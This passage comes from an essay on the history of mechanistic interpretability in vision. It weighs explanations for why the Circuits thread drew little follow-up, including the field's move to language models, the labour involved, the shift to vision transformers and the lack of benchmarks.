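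The complaints show that language research had plenty of people who knew the subject well enough to object. They were about work on language, and Belinkov was not criticizing an Anthropic article, so they don't show that the Circuits thread had rediscovered anything in vision. Belinkov also invited the newcomers to submit to his community's conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them the same year. Many language researchers later started calling their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders liked the term.

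Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older language community, so they know its history best. Their account of vision is brief and leaves out Network Dissection, a line of work on individual neurons that began in 2017. The contrast between the two fields was probably less sharp than they suggest. Still, the few vision groups that studied neurons had nothing like the language community's workshop and conference track.

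The authors' departure can't fully explain the amount of follow-up. They were still publishing on vision until April 2021, and outsiders could have continued afterwards, as Hamblin and colleagues did. But a year is a short time for other groups to read the articles and finish their own papers, so it is hard to say whether interest was already weak or the departure cut it short.

Vision researchers eventually organised around the subject themselves. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues ran the *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* workshop at CVPR in 2025. None of the eight organisers had written for the thread. They included Amil Dravid, who had worked on *Rosetta Neurons*, and Ashkan Khakzar, who had studied critical pathways in 2021. Vision researchers with related interests took several years to form a visible group, and the people who might have brought them together earlier had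 gone to work on something else.

### The change from convolutional networks to transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in late 2020, a few months after *Zoom In*. The new design made some of the thread's methods difficult to use. In a simple convolutional network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before:

xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ)

Here xₖ is what layer k receives and fₖ is the calculation it carries out. A transformer layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream:

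xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + fₖ(xₖ)

A neuron in the tenth layer can therefore use the output of any earlier layer directly, and the neurons just before it may be irrelevant. Attention causes a second problem, because which patches exchange information depends on the image. In a convolutional network, a fixed grid of weights shows that a car detector responds to wheels below windows, but a transformer's attention layers have no equivalent grid.

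Nanda also said in the AXRP interview that features in image models often seemed to line up with single neurons, while superposition appeared to be common in transformers. The thread had found plenty of superposition in InceptionV1 too, so the difference is one of degree, but it gave researchers another reason not to study transformers neuron by neuron.

The shared transformer design let vision researchers borrow methods from language research. One of these, the logit lens, skips a model's remaining layers and applies its final step early, to show what the model would predict at that point. It can be applied directly only if the data stays the same size from layer to layer, which is true of many transformers but not of most convolutional networks. Joseph and Nanda tried the method on a vision transformer with a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. The model classified the cat and toilet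 patches correctly, although it had been trained only to label whole images. At earlier layers, it had classified the animal as a dog.

Joseph and Nanda said they started with vision transformers because so many techniques for language models carry over to them. The shift to transformers may therefore have reduced follow-up in vision at first and increased it later.

Some of the techniques don't carry over well to vision. Joseph and colleagues found that their autoencoders needed more than 500 active features to describe one image patch in the CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 for one token (a word or part of a word) in GPT-2 Small. This may be partly because CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch has to hold more information. When the researchers allowed only 64 or 128 active features, some still had several unrelated meanings.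 They thought vision might need its own training methods.

Recent work has moved in this direction. CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025), the proceedings of the CVPR workshop, includes papers on sparse autoencoders and on a version of the logit lens for vision transformers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) reviewed the wider field. They set out to cover language models, vision transformers and other transformers, and included related architectures only when these were relevant to the methods. That scope is a good indication of what two reviewers considered central in 2026, but it doesn't explain why attention moved. The review also can't be used to estimate how many studies of convolutional networks exist, since its criteria would exclude most of them.

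The shift to transformers also came too late to explain the first response, and it didn't stop researchers from using older networks. InceptionV1 was already out of date when the thread began, and Hamblin, Rajaram, Kowal and their colleagues all studied convolutional networks after transformers had become popular. The shift is a better explanation for the kind of follow-up vision researchers did than for how little they did.

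### Which explanations have the most support

The move to language models is the best-supported explanation. The dates fit, the thread's planned articles never appeared, and both its authors and many newcomers worked on language instead. The move also explains the contrast between the two fields. The labour and the missing benchmark can't explain it alone, because language researchers faced both problems.

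The second explanation is the labour that the analysis required. Later vision researchers nearly always automated the work, and those who built tools described the lack of tools as an obstacle. Language researchers accepted similar labour when they thought the results mattered enough, so the labour probably deterred vision researchers only because they expected too little in return.

The change of architecture ranks third. It convincingly explains why so few people continued to read weights as the thread had done, but it explains the small number of papers less well. The lack of a benchmark ranks fourth because the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Publication outside conferences has the least support as a cause by itself, since "Feature Visualization" and Anthropic's articles also appeared outside conferences and spread widely, but it may have made the lack of a benchmark harder to overcome.

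The order of the first three explanations is uncertain. Vision transformers arrived in late 2020, the last Circuits article came out in April 2021, Distill stopped accepting submissions that July, and Anthropic's first transformer articles followed in December. Because these changes came within little more than a year, a fall in vision work after 2021 would fit several explanations equally well. The effect of the Olah team's move is especially hard to separate from that of the general shift to language models, because some of the people who might have continued the thread would probably have left vision even if the team had stayed.
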